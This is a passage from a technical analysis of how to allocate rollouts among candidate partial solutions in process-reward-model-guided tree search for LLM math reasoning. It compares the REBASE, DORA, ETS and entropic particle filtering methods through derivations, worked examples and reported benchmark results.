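Here the mean of the distribution, $w_i$, is the candidate's PRM score, rescaled so that all the scores add up to 1. The *concentration* $\kappa$ measures how closely the true chances cluster around the scores. The variance is $w_i(1-w_i)/(\kappa+1)$, so for a candidate with $w_i = 0.4$ the standard deviation is 0.05 at $\kappa = 100$, 0.15 at $\kappa = 10$ and 0.35 at $\kappa = 1$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the distribution approaches one in which the candidate has a 40% chance of being one that always succeeds and a 60% chance of being one that always fails.

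The best allocation is the one that minimises the expected chance of total failure,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_1)^{B_1}(1-p_2)^{B_2}\cdots(1-p_k)^{B_k}\big] \quad\text{with}\quad B_1+B_2+\cdots+B_k=N$$

This model requires the outcomes of the rollouts to be independent, so that their failure probabilities can be multiplied. The errors in the scores must also be independent, because otherwise the expectation of the product would not equal the product of the expectations. Candidates that share an idea violate both conditions.

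### The three published cases

Wang and colleagues give the best allocation for three ranges of $\kappa$.

- As $\kappa \to 0$, each of the highest-scoring candidates gets one rollout, until either the candidates or the rollouts run out. Any rollouts left over can go anywhere, because a second attempt at an all-or-nothing candidate always ends like the first.
- As $\kappa \to \infty$, the scores are exact and the top candidate gets every rollout. This is beam search with a single survivor.
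- For values in between, the allocation is approximately $B_i \approx (N + k\kappa)\,w_i - \kappa$.

With four candidates scored $w$ = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and ten rollouts to divide among them, the approximate formula gives 4.6, 3.2, 1.8 and 0.4 rollouts at $\kappa = 1$. At $\kappa = 10$ it gives 10, 5, 0 and −5, but a candidate can't receive a negative number of rollouts. Dropping the last two candidates, rescaling the other two scores to sum to 1 and applying the formula again gives a sensible allocation of 7.1 and 2.9.

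### The exact rule

The paper stops at the approximation, but an exact rule follows from a formula in its proof. The derivation and the worked numbers below go beyond what Wang and colleagues published. Their formula for the expected chance that all $B_i$ rollouts on candidate $i$ fail can be written as

$$\left(1-\frac{\kappa w_i}{\kappa}\right)\left(1-\frac{\kappa w_i}{\kappa+1}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{\kappa w_i}{\kappa+B_i-1}\right)$$

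Each fraction $\kappa w_i/(\kappa+r)$ is the estimated chance that the next rollout succeeds if the first $r$ have failed. For $w_i = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 1$, the estimate falls from 40% to 20% after one failure and to 13% after two. At $\kappa = 10$ it falls only to 36% and 33%, because a larger $\kappa$ means the score is more reliable, so each failure lowers the estimate less.

Minimising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors. If candidate $i$ already has $B_i$ rollouts, one more adds

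$$-\log\left(1-\frac{\kappa w_i}{\kappa+B_i}\right)$$

to that sum. This value is largest for the candidate with the largest

$$\frac{w_i}{\kappa+B_i}$$

so the rule hands out rollouts one at a time, always to that candidate. Since each further rollout on a candidate is worth less than the one before, taking the most valuable rollout at every step also gives the best total. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, a different team, prove the corresponding result for dividing rollouts among problems while training a model. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) also uses a one-at-a-time rule in training, with the same form of Beta distribution and a concentration of 4.

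The table applies the rule to the four candidates and ten rollouts. It also shows the chance of at least one correct solution under two fixed allocations, one proportional to the scores and one that gives all ten rollouts to the first candidate.

| $\kappa$ | Best allocation | Coverage with best | Coverage with 4, 3, 2, 1 | Coverage with 10, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Any with at least one each | 69.8% | 69.8% | 40.0% |
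| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 97.4% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Very large | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% |

In these four cases, trusting the scores too much lowers the chance of a correct solution far more than trusting them too little. Proportional allocation is never more than two points below the best allocation, while putting all the compute on the first candidate loses thirty points when the scores are unreliable.

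### Testing the case for proportional allocation

Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim for proportional allocation, which they identify with REBASE. They say it is optimal when candidates are independent, and they take $\kappa \to 0$ as their default setting. Yet their result for $\kappa \to 0$ is one rollout per candidate. With ten rollouts and four candidates, the two answers are compatible because proportional allocation gives every candidate at least one rollout. With only four rollouts, they conflict, because the proportional shares of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 round to 2, 1, 1 and 0, whereas the exact rule gives each candidate one.

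| $\kappa$ | Best allocation of four rollouts |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1/3 to 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 to 9 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Above 9 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the rounded proportional allocation is not optimal. Its coverage is 66.4%, slightly below the 69.8% for one rollout each.

The claim seems to come from using the approximate formula outside its range. Setting $\kappa = 0$ in $(N+k\kappa)w_i-\kappa$ gives $Nw_i$, a proportional split. But the derivation assumes that $\kappa + B_i$ is much larger than 1, so when $\kappa$ is near zero, the formula holds only if every candidate receives many rollouts. That rarely happens in the search loop. Each of the N rollouts writes one step and so produces one candidate, which leaves about N candidates to share N rollouts, an average of about one each.

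A second derivation in the paper's appendix has the same problem. It obtains the proportional split by maximising $\sum_i w_i \log B_i$. The logarithm approximates the value of the rollouts a candidate receives after its first, but as $\kappa$ approaches zero, the value of those later rollouts vanishes and only the first one matters.

Rounded proportional allocation is exactly optimal at $\kappa = 1/2$, provided that the rounded numbers add up to N. If $Nw_i$ rounds to $B_i$, then $Nw_i$ lies between $B_i - \tfrac12$ and $B_i + \tfrac12$. The last rollout that candidate $i$ received therefore had a priority of

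$$\frac{w_i}{\tfrac12 + (B_i-1)} \ge \frac1N$$

and the next one would have a priority of

$$\frac{w_i}{\tfrac12 + B_i} \le \frac1N$$

Every rollout that the rule gave is worth at least as much as any it withheld, so the allocation can't be improved. Scores with $\kappa = 1/2$ are still very unreliable. For $w_i = 0.4$ the standard deviation is 0.40, compared with 0.49 in the all-or-nothing case. Proportional allocation therefore suits scores that are poor but still somewhat informative.

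If the model is right, REBASE's good results are evidence for a larger $\kappa$, although Wang and colleagues argue that they support the $\kappa \to 0$ setting. When there are about as many candidates as rollouts, that setting gives each candidate one rollout. This is independent sampling, which was much less accurate than REBASE in their tests.

Very large values of $\kappa$ also look wrong. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a greedy search that samples several next steps and keeps only the one with the highest PRM score, as the $\kappa \to \infty$ case prescribes. Averaged over 23 sets of problems, this search scored 71.6% with six samples per step and 71.2% with twenty, compared with 72.7% for best-of-N with eight complete solutions.

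### How reliable the scores are

Measured errors give a rough idea of $\kappa$. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared PRM scores with the fraction of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a pairing that Wang and colleagues also used, the mean squared error on MATH-500 was 0.241, of which 0.223 came from overestimates.

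The Beta model can't represent such a bias, because its scores are right on average. Park and colleagues then retrained the PRM's output layer on continuations from the policy model, which reduced the error to 0.069. The mean squared error in the Beta model is at most $0.25/(\kappa+1)$, so this result implies a $\kappa$ of at most about 2.6. The true $\kappa$ could be somewhat higher, because the measured success rates contain sampling noise. The errors are also averaged over many problems, whereas a search compares candidates for the same problem.

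Part of the bias arises because a PRM learns the success rate of whichever model produced its training labels. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score $r$ accordingly. If $q_1$ is the true chance of success for the model behind the labels and $q_2$ the chance for the model running the search, then

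$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

On problems that combine text and images, they found that the errors in the scores were centred on zero when the test problems resembled the training data, but that the scores were too high on average when a weaker model wrote the continuations. A smaller $\kappa$ allows for errors centred on zero but does not correct scores that are too high on average. Park and colleagues point out that calibration matters for dividing a budget but not for beam search, which uses only the order of the scores.

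The reliability of PRM scores also changes as a solution gets longer. Cinquin and colleagues found that the scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If $\kappa$ rose during the search, the exact rule would spread rollouts widely at first and concentrate them later. Wang and colleagues list their assumption that confidence stays low as a limitation.

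A PRM can also estimate a separate $\kappa$ for each partial solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM on counts, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations, to output both a mean and a concentration. If the counts for similar partial solutions vary more than chance would explain, the PRM can fit them better by lowering the concentration. With separate values, the exact rule's priority becomes $\kappa_i w_i/(\kappa_i+B_i)$. Suppose two candidates both have a mean of 0.5, but their concentrations are 1 and 19. Their first rollouts are equally valuable. After one failure, the estimated chance of success is 25% for the first and 47.5% for the second, so extra rollouts go to the second, whose score is more reliable.

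Li and colleagues do roughly the opposite, continuing from partial solutions whose scores are uncertain. Their search scores each batch of rollouts before choosing the next, so a rollout from an uncertain partial solution can also inform later choices. The objective above leaves out the value of this information because it fixes the whole allocation in advance. On problems with images, their full method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating 16 complete solutions from scratch and was slightly more accurate. But when it did not stop early once one solution was clearly ahead, it was no more accurate than the 16 solutions in any of the eight comparisons.

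Other methods use uncertainty but keep the proportional rule. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide which candidates the PRM should score again, then divides the rollouts by REBASE's formula.

### Scores as success probabilities

The model treats the rescaled scores $w_i$ as chances of success, although rescaling makes them add up to 1, which real chances need not do. If 64 candidates each have a 50% chance of success, rescaling gives each a $w_i$ of 1/64. With one rollout each, the model then predicts 63% coverage, although at least one correct solution is practically certain.

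Dividing every score by the same total doesn't affect the allocation, because the values $w_i/(\kappa+B_i)$ stay in the same order. But REBASE rescales the scores with an exponential, which changes the ratios between candidates. In the running example, where A, B, C and D have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its weights at $T_b = 0.1$ are 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. D would have about a 1% chance of success if these weights were probabilities, whereas the PRM's estimate was 50%.

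The table shows how the exact rule would divide 16 rollouts among A, B, C and D with each set of weights.

| $\kappa$ | Scores divided by their total | REBASE's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 11, 4, 1, 0 |
| 10 | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 16, 0, 0, 0 |

No value of $\kappa$ produces REBASE's allocation of 11, 4, 1 and 0 rollouts from the plain scores. The choice of weights matters even more when there are as many candidates as rollouts. If the lowest score is 0.5 and the highest is 0.9, giving each candidate one rollout is optimal for any $\kappa$ below 1.25 with plain scores, but only for $\kappa$ below about 0.02 with REBASE's weights. The balance temperature therefore has much of the effect on the allocation that $\kappa$ is supposed to have, and nothing in the model justifies setting it to 0.1.

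### Coverage or a correct vote

Wang and colleagues aim to maximise coverage, but their experiments instead measure accuracy after weighted voting and the share of sampled solutions that are correct. In their model, the expected number of correct solutions is $\sum_i B_i w_i$, which is largest when the top candidate gets every rollout, whatever the value of $\kappa$.

The best allocation under voting is different again. This example uses the same four candidates, with $w$ = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\kappa$ close to zero. It assumes that all continuations of a flawed candidate reach the same wrong answer, that different flawed candidates reach different wrong answers, and that ties are broken at random. With four rollouts, the results are as follows.

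| Allocation | Coverage | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 69.8% | 36.7% |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 66.4% | 41.8% |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Giving each candidate one rollout produces the highest coverage but the lowest voting accuracy, because the correct answer often appears only once among four different answers. The proportional allocation has slightly lower coverage but higher voting accuracy, because it gives the strongest candidate two rollouts, which agree on the answer when that candidate is sound.

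## Allocating to solutions or to reasoning directions

The allocation rules described so far score candidates one at a time, and the theory behind them assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently. But a policy model often writes the same idea several times in different words, and if the idea is wrong, every version fails. Wang and colleagues call such a group a reasoning direction. They argue that a search should first divide its rollouts among directions, then among the candidates within each one.

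### How crowding changes the split

Suppose eight candidates with equal PRM scores share 16 rollouts. Six use the same algebraic argument, and the other two use the same geometric one. Solution-level allocation gives every candidate two rollouts, so the algebraic approach gets 12 and the geometric approach gets 4. Direction-level allocation gives each approach 8, so each algebraic candidate gets 1⅓ rollouts on average and each geometric candidate gets 4.

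In general, let direction $j$ contain $k_j$ candidates, all with PRM score $R_j$. Let $v_j = e^{R_j/T_b}$ be the weight that REBASE, the reward-proportional rule, gives each of them. The whole direction then receives

$$B_j^{\text{solution}} = N\,\frac{k_j v_j}{\sum_l k_l v_l} \qquad\text{or}\qquad B_j^{\text{direction}} = N\,\frac{v_j}{\sum_l v_l}$$

The two formulas differ only in the factor $k_j$, which can outweigh the scores. If the six algebraic candidates each score 0.6 and the two geometric ones each score 0.7, REBASE with a balance temperature of 0.1 gives 8.4 rollouts to algebra and 7.6 to geometry. Algebra gets more rollouts despite its lower score because it has more candidates. Direction-level allocation gives algebra 4.3 and geometry 11.7.

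### What the proof assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that solution-level allocation is suboptimal unless every direction has the same number of candidates. Let $Q_j$ be direction $j$'s share of the budget under direction-level allocation, and $\hat Q_j$ its share under solution-level allocation. The proof rates an allocation by the utility

$$\sum_j Q_j \log B_j$$

and subtracts the utility of the second allocation from that of the first, which leaves

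$$\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{\hat Q_j}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example, $Q$ is (1/2, 1/2) and $\hat Q$ is (3/4, 1/4), so the gap is 0.14.

The result depends on the weights $Q_j$ in the utility, because for any weights that add up to 1, the best allocation is proportional to them. Wang and colleagues chose weights that don't depend on how many candidates a direction has, so the best allocation doesn't depend on that number either. With $\hat Q_j$ as the weights, the same argument would favour solution-level allocation, and the even split would fall short by 0.13. The proof therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a direction with more candidates should get more rollouts.

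The utility is also a poor substitute for coverage when scores are very unreliable, as the previous section explained for single candidates. If each of the two directions has a 50% chance of always succeeding and otherwise always fails, any allocation that tries both has 75% coverage. Splits of 12–4 and 8–8 are therefore equally good, but the utility ranks 8–8 higher.

### How DORA estimates directions

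A search has no list of the directions its candidates follow. The method that Wang and colleagues propose, Direction-Oriented Resource Allocation (DORA), estimates how crowded each candidate's direction is from the similarity of the texts. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. An embedding model turns each candidate into a vector $e_i$, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Wang and colleagues use BGE-M3, a small open model that accepts long inputs.
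2. DORA computes the cosine similarity of every pair of candidates, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction:
$$S_{ij} = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$
3. It turns each row of similarities into shares that add up to 1, with a temperature $T_s$ of 0.01:
$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/T_s}}{\sum_{l} e^{S_{il}/T_s}}$$
4. The share that a candidate assigns to itself, $\gamma_i = P_{ii}$, is its *uniqueness*.
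5. DORA multiplies each candidate's REBASE weight $w_i$ by its uniqueness and rescales the results to add up to 1:
$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\gamma_i}{\sum_l w_l\gamma_l}$$
6. Candidate $i$ receives $Nw_i'$ rollouts, rounded to a whole number.

Since every text has a similarity of 1 with itself, the uniqueness simplifies to

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq i} e^{-(1-S_{il})/T_s}}$$

The denominator is a soft count of the candidates in the direction. An identical text adds 1 to it, and an unrelated text adds almost nothing. If six texts are identical, each has a uniqueness of 1/6, and together they count as one candidate.

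In the algebra-and-geometry example, if texts within a group have a similarity of 0.99 and the two groups are far enough apart that neither affects the other's count, each neighbour adds $e^{-1} = 0.37$ to the count. An algebraic candidate has five neighbours and a uniqueness of $1/(1+5\times0.37) = 0.35$, while a geometric one has one neighbour and a uniqueness of 0.73. The group totals are 6 × 0.35 = 2.11 and 2 × 0.73 = 1.46, so algebra gets about 9.5 rollouts and geometry 6.5. This split is a little over halfway from the solution-level split to the direction-level one.

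The exact shares are 1.6 rollouts for each algebraic candidate and 3.3 for each geometric one, which round to 2 and 3. Algebra then gets 12 rollouts and geometry gets 6, for a total of 18, which is two over budget. At small budgets, rounding can therefore undo much of the correction.

### How similar two texts must be

Because $T_s$ is so small, DORA groups only texts whose embeddings are almost identical. The table shows the unrounded split in the same example for different similarities within the groups.

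| Similarity within groups | What each neighbour adds to the count | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.995 | 0.61 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.00005 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

Two texts count as distinct when their similarity is below about 0.95, and DORA then gives the same allocation as REBASE. Similarity between the groups also weakens the correction. If texts have a similarity of 0.99 within a group and 0.97 across the two groups, the split moves from 9.5–6.5 to 10.1–5.9.

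Wang and colleagues prove that DORA produces the direction-level allocation, but the proof replaces a candidate's uniqueness with one over the size of its group. The algorithm matches this substitution only when texts in the same direction have the same embedding and texts in different directions are clearly further apart. Otherwise its allocation falls between the solution-level and direction-level rules, at a point that depends on $T_s$, the embedding model and how the policy model phrases its steps.

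Text similarity is also an indirect measure of whether two candidates will fail together. Two copies of one partial solution may differ in approach at their latest step, but they share all the earlier text, so their embeddings are probably close. Two independent solutions that use the same idea in different words may be further apart. DORA is therefore likely to respond to shared ancestry as well as shared ideas, and the effect of ancestry is likely to be stronger late in a search, when copies have more text in common. DORA can also group a correct step with one that differs only by a sign, which reduces the weight of both and leaves only their PRM scores to separate them.

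### Accuracy and cost on small models

Wang and colleagues tested DORA on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. All the search methods used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and budgets of 16 to 256 rollouts. DORA had the highest accuracy for every model, benchmark and budget, and its lead over REBASE grew with the budget.

The clearest figures are for the one-billion-parameter Llama on MATH-500, where DORA with 64 rollouts was slightly more accurate than REBASE with 256.

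| | REBASE, 256 rollouts | DORA, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| Policy model FLOPs | 3.88 × 10¹⁴ | 0.85 × 10¹⁴ |
| PRM FLOPs | 27.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.92 × 10¹⁴ |
| Embedding model FLOPs | 0 | 2.16 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total FLOPs | 31.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.92 × 10¹⁴ |
| Latency | 490 s | 124 s |

DORA used 3.5 times fewer FLOPs and took a quarter of the time. The PRM accounted for 66% of DORA's FLOPs, the embedding model that compares solutions for 24%, and the policy model that writes them for only 9%.

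The saving comes entirely from running a quarter as many rollouts. Per rollout, DORA needed 15% more arithmetic than REBASE and about the same time. REBASE with 64 rollouts would therefore need less arithmetic than DORA with 64, so DORA's value depends on how much more accurate it is with that many rollouts. If REBASE does no better with 64 rollouts than with 256, DORA's advantage is at least 1.3 points, or six to seven of the 500 problems. When the accuracy curves are nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in compute, so even a small advantage can produce a ratio such as 3.5.

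On MATH problems of levels 1 and 2, the methods scored about the same once they had a moderate budget. On levels 3 to 5, DORA's lead widened as the budget grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that harder problems need longer solutions, which means more rounds of allocation.

The share of sampled solutions that were correct also rose. Since every method used the same selection rule, DORA's gain comes at least partly from producing more correct solutions. This is more than the theory predicts. If algebra and geometry are equally likely to succeed per rollout, moving rollouts from one to the other can raise the chance of at least one correct solution, but it doesn't change the average number of correct solutions. That number can rise within a round only if the less crowded directions are better than the crowded ones. Otherwise the gain must build up over several rounds, because a direction that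 survives can receive more rollouts when later scores show that it is sound.

### When an even split finds more correct solutions

A simple calculation shows when the choice between the two rules matters. Assume that a direction is either workable or hopeless. In a workable one, each rollout has a 20% chance of producing a correct solution, and in a hopeless one, no rollout succeeds. If a direction is workable with probability $q$, the chance that all $B$ of its rollouts fail is

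$$1-q+q\,(0.8)^B$$

and the search fails if both directions fail. With $q = 0.5$ for both algebra and geometry, the 8–8 split finds a correct solution 65.9% of the time and the 12–4 split 62.3%. Every further rollout on algebra is worth less than the one before, because if twelve attempts have failed, the approach itself is probably hopeless.

This assumes that the number of candidates using an approach is unrelated to whether it works. If the more popular approach is more likely to work, say with probability 0.75 for algebra and 0.25 for geometry, the 12–4 split succeeds 74.3% of the time and the 8–8 split 70.2%. The best split is 13–3, at 74.4%. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the 12–4 and 8–8 splits are equally good when algebra's probability is about 0.61 and geometry's is about 0.39, so a moderate link between popularity and success is enough to reverse the ranking.

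The problem's difficulty also matters. The table keeps both directions at $q = 0.5$ and varies the chance that a rollout succeeds in a workable direction.

| Chance per rollout in a workable direction | 8–8 | 12–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| 10% | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 74.8% | 73.4% |

The split matters most on problems of intermediate difficulty. If rollouts rarely succeed, almost any way of dividing 16 of them is equally useful, and if they often succeed, four are usually enough to find a workable approach. With a larger budget, the range where the split matters most shifts toward harder problems.

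If both approaches were known to be workable, the split would not matter, because 16 rollouts with a 20% chance of success each give 97.2% coverage however they are divided. Direction-level allocation is useful only because the scores may be wrong and the same mistake may affect a whole direction.

### Whether candidate counts are bias or evidence

Wang and colleagues treat the number of candidates in a reasoning direction as a bias to remove. Majority voting instead assumes that a model reaches the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Particle filtering also keeps the counts, because they reflect how often the policy model takes each approach. Whether it is better to keep the counts or correct for them depends on where they come from.

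In the first round, the policy model writes every candidate independently. If six of eight use algebra, the model tends to use algebra for this problem, which may reflect training on similar problems or a common mistake. The count is useful to the allocation rule only if popular approaches succeed more often than rarer ones with the same PRM score. One could measure this by grouping first steps by approach, generating many completions from each step, and comparing the success rates of popular and rare approaches with equal PRM scores.

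From the second round on, the counts also depend on earlier allocations. When REBASE gives high scorers extra copies, their whole line of reasoning gets more rollouts in the next round. The table shows how this effect compounds under different rules for two lines that start with equal numbers of candidates and score 0.9 and 0.8 in every round. Each figure is the first line's rollouts divided by the second's, ignoring rounding.

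| Rule | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBASE, $T_b = 0.1$ | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| REBASE, $T_b = 0.2$ | 1.6 | 4.5 | 148 |
| Exact direction-level allocation, $T_b = 0.1$ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Only direction-level allocation keeps the ratio constant. DORA's advantage may therefore come more from preventing earlier scores from compounding than from recognising ideas. This would also explain why its lead is larger on hard problems, which take more rounds to solve.

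Under this explanation, DORA's gain over REBASE depends on REBASE's balance temperature. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1, following the original paper. In *ETS*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 0.2, which they describe as the default in REBASE's published code. The compounding is much weaker at that setting. Comparing DORA with REBASE at several balance temperatures would show how much of the gain requires an embedding model.

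### A later test with fifteen pairs of models

The broadest test of DORA by another group is in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, which includes it as a baseline. The experiments pair five policy models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with each of three PRMs. On MATH-500, DORA beat REBASE in all 15 pairs, averaging 68.8% accuracy against 65.7% over budgets of 4 to 256. On AIME 2024, it was ahead in 12 of the 15 pairs, but the average accuracies, 13.6% and 12.2%, differed by less than half a question.

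The next table averages the MATH-500 results over the five policy models and all the budgets.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Separate search trees | REBASE | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 61.4% | 58.5% | 58.4% | 61.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.0% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.7% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 72.5% |

DORA beats REBASE by about three points with every PRM. With the two better PRMs, separate search trees also beat REBASE by more than a point, even without an embedding model. Fixing each tree's budget from the start prevents compounding between trees. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that REBASE beat separate trees by more than five points with their one-billion-parameter model at 256 rollouts. The averages here include much smaller budgets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

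One of the paper's ablations also suggests that the settings of the REBASE baseline matter. The paper's own search scores each candidate several times with random parts of the PRM switched off, and treats disagreement among the scores as a sign of uncertainty. Without these uncertainty estimates, the search works much like REBASE, with a listed balance temperature of 0.2. In the three pairs tested, this simplified version beat the REBASE baseline on MATH-500 by 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3 points. It matched DORA in one pair, was about a point behind in another and was five points behind in the third. Better settings may therefore close some or all of the gap between REBASE and DORA, depending on the pair.

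With the uncertainty estimates included, the search averaged 70.6% on MATH-500, 1.8 points above DORA. The paper reports an average of 73.7% for a version that also learns its settings, but the 15 results in its table average 72.4%, which reduces the lead over DORA from the stated 4.9 points to 3.6. Both versions beat DORA while dividing rollouts at the solution level, which suggests that more reliable scores can help at least as much as counting directions. The paper calls the two corrections complementary, since one improves the scores and the other changes how the search uses them, but it didn't test them together.

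### Effect on the final vote

An even split between directions can also change which answer wins a weighted vote. Suppose that every algebraic solution reaches the same wrong answer and every geometric solution reaches the correct one. The PRM scores each finished algebraic solution at 0.6 and each geometric one at 0.9. With 12 algebraic and 4 geometric solutions, the wrong answer gets a total of 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 and the correct one gets 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. With 8 of each, the totals are 4.8 and 7.2, so the correct answer wins.

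If algebra is the correct approach and the scores stay the same, the 12–4 split returns the correct answer and the 8–8 split returns the wrong one. With an 8–8 split, the answer with the higher average PRM score always wins, whereas a plain majority vote would end in a tie. With a 12–4 split, the less popular answer wins only if its average score is more than three times as high. Direction-level allocation therefore gives the PRM more influence over the final answer and the policy model less.

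This favours DORA when the PRM rates approaches more accurately than the policy model does. That was probably true for Wang and colleagues, whose PRM was larger than any of their policy models. With a weak PRM, the extra influence can lower accuracy. In the later test, DORA guided by Math-Shepherd was less accurate on MATH-500 than best-of-N for three of the five policy models, including the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with which DORA scored 80.4% and best-of-N 82.7%.

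Real solutions rarely divide so neatly, because algebra and geometry can lead to the same correct answer. When they do, their votes add up however the solutions are split between them. An even split then gives the correct answer support from two approaches whose errors are less likely to coincide. Weighted voting gives no extra weight to this agreement, since it counts eight solutions from two approaches the same as eight from one.

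### Comparison with Entropic Particle Filtering

Entropic Particle Filtering, which evens out the weights when a few candidates dominate, is also meant to keep one line of reasoning from taking over. Giannone and colleagues describe it as a way to limit the effects of the solution-level bias that DORA corrects. However, it monitors the effective sample size, which depends only on the weights, so it doesn't detect duplicate approaches. In the algebra-and-geometry example, all eight candidates have equal weights, so the effective sample size is at its maximum and the method doesn't change the 3-to-1 ratio, whereas DORA would respond to the duplicates. If eight different approaches received very unequal scores, Entropic Particle Filtering would flatten the weights, while DORA would find no duplicates and divide the rollouts as REBASE does.

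Their AIME comparison, in which the entropic method was competitive with DORA or better at most budgets, used only Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the exams have too few questions to establish which method is better. In their main AIME 2024 experiment with this model, accuracy averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 was 7.2% for best-of-N, 8.4% for beam search, 9.0% for ordinary particle filtering and 11.2% for the entropic version. The gap between the lowest and highest is four percentage points, or little more than one question out of 30. These budgets also cover only the lower part of the range that Wang and colleagues tested, and DORA's advantage over REBASE was greatest at the upper end.

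### Removing similar candidates to save memory

Hooper and colleagues propose Efficient Tree Search (ETS), which also groups candidates, but to reduce memory use while trying to match REBASE's accuracy. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. Partial solutions with the same beginning can share the cache for that part but need separate storage after they diverge, so solutions that diverge early use more memory.

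Pursuing several reasoning directions takes longer even when the number of rollouts and FLOPs stays about the same. With 256 rollouts and a 34-billion-parameter model, REBASE needed about as many FLOPs as beam search and separate trees, but it took much longer because its more varied candidates had less text in common, so the hardware had to move more data.

ETS gives each possible selection of candidates a value and keeps the selection with the highest one:

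$$\text{value} = r - \lambda_b\,m + \lambda_d\,c$$

Here $r$ is the selected candidates' share of the total REBASE allocation, with each candidate's allocation rounded up, $m$ is the fraction of the search tree's steps that they need, and $c$ is the fraction of the groups that they cover. The first term rewards high scores, the second penalises memory use, and the third rewards covering different approaches. ETS then removes the other candidates and applies REBASE to the selected ones.

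ETS forms the groups by embedding only the latest step of each candidate, using a model trained on mathematical sentences, and merging steps whose cosine distance is below a fixed threshold. Hooper and colleagues give an example of two first steps that express the same content in different words, for a question about running speeds. One defines average speed as total distance divided by total time, and the other proposes to find it by dividing the distance travelled by the time taken. Embedding only the latest step makes ETS less sensitive than DORA to shared ancestry, though it may group two solutions that reached the same kind of step by different routes.

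In the algebra-and-geometry example, suppose that the candidates share no earlier steps and that each adds one node to the tree. With $\lambda_b = 1.5$ and $\lambda_d = 1$, keeping $s$ candidates that cover both groups gives a value of

$$\frac{s}{8} - 1.5\cdot\frac{s}{8} + 1 = 1-\frac{s}{16}$$

which is largest at $s = 2$. ETS keeps one algebraic and one geometric candidate, and REBASE then gives each of them 8 rollouts. Without the third term, it would keep a single candidate and give it all 16. In this case, ETS produces the same 8–8 split as direction-level allocation, but it discards the duplicates outright, including any that differ in an important detail.

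Hooper and colleagues report the following results on MATH-500 with Llemma-34B.

| Rollouts | REBASE | ETS | ETS without the grouping term | Cache reduction, ETS | Cache reduction, without the grouping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.2% | 47.0% | 47.2% | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 64 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 256 | 52.0% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 1.8× | 1.7× |

With 256 rollouts, the smaller cache let the system process 1.4 times as many problems in the same time. Accuracy stayed level partly because Hooper and colleagues chose the largest memory penalty $\lambda_b$ that lowered it by no more than 0.2 points.

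The version without groups was just as accurate, and it saved slightly less memory at 64 and 256 rollouts and slightly more at 16. Grouping similar steps therefore added little. If crowded directions were a major cause of error, ETS should have beaten both REBASE and its own ungrouped version, because it removes duplicates before dividing the budget. The weaker compounding at a balance temperature of 0.2, the different models, and the requirement to save memory may each explain why it didn't.

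### Redundancy in reasoning models

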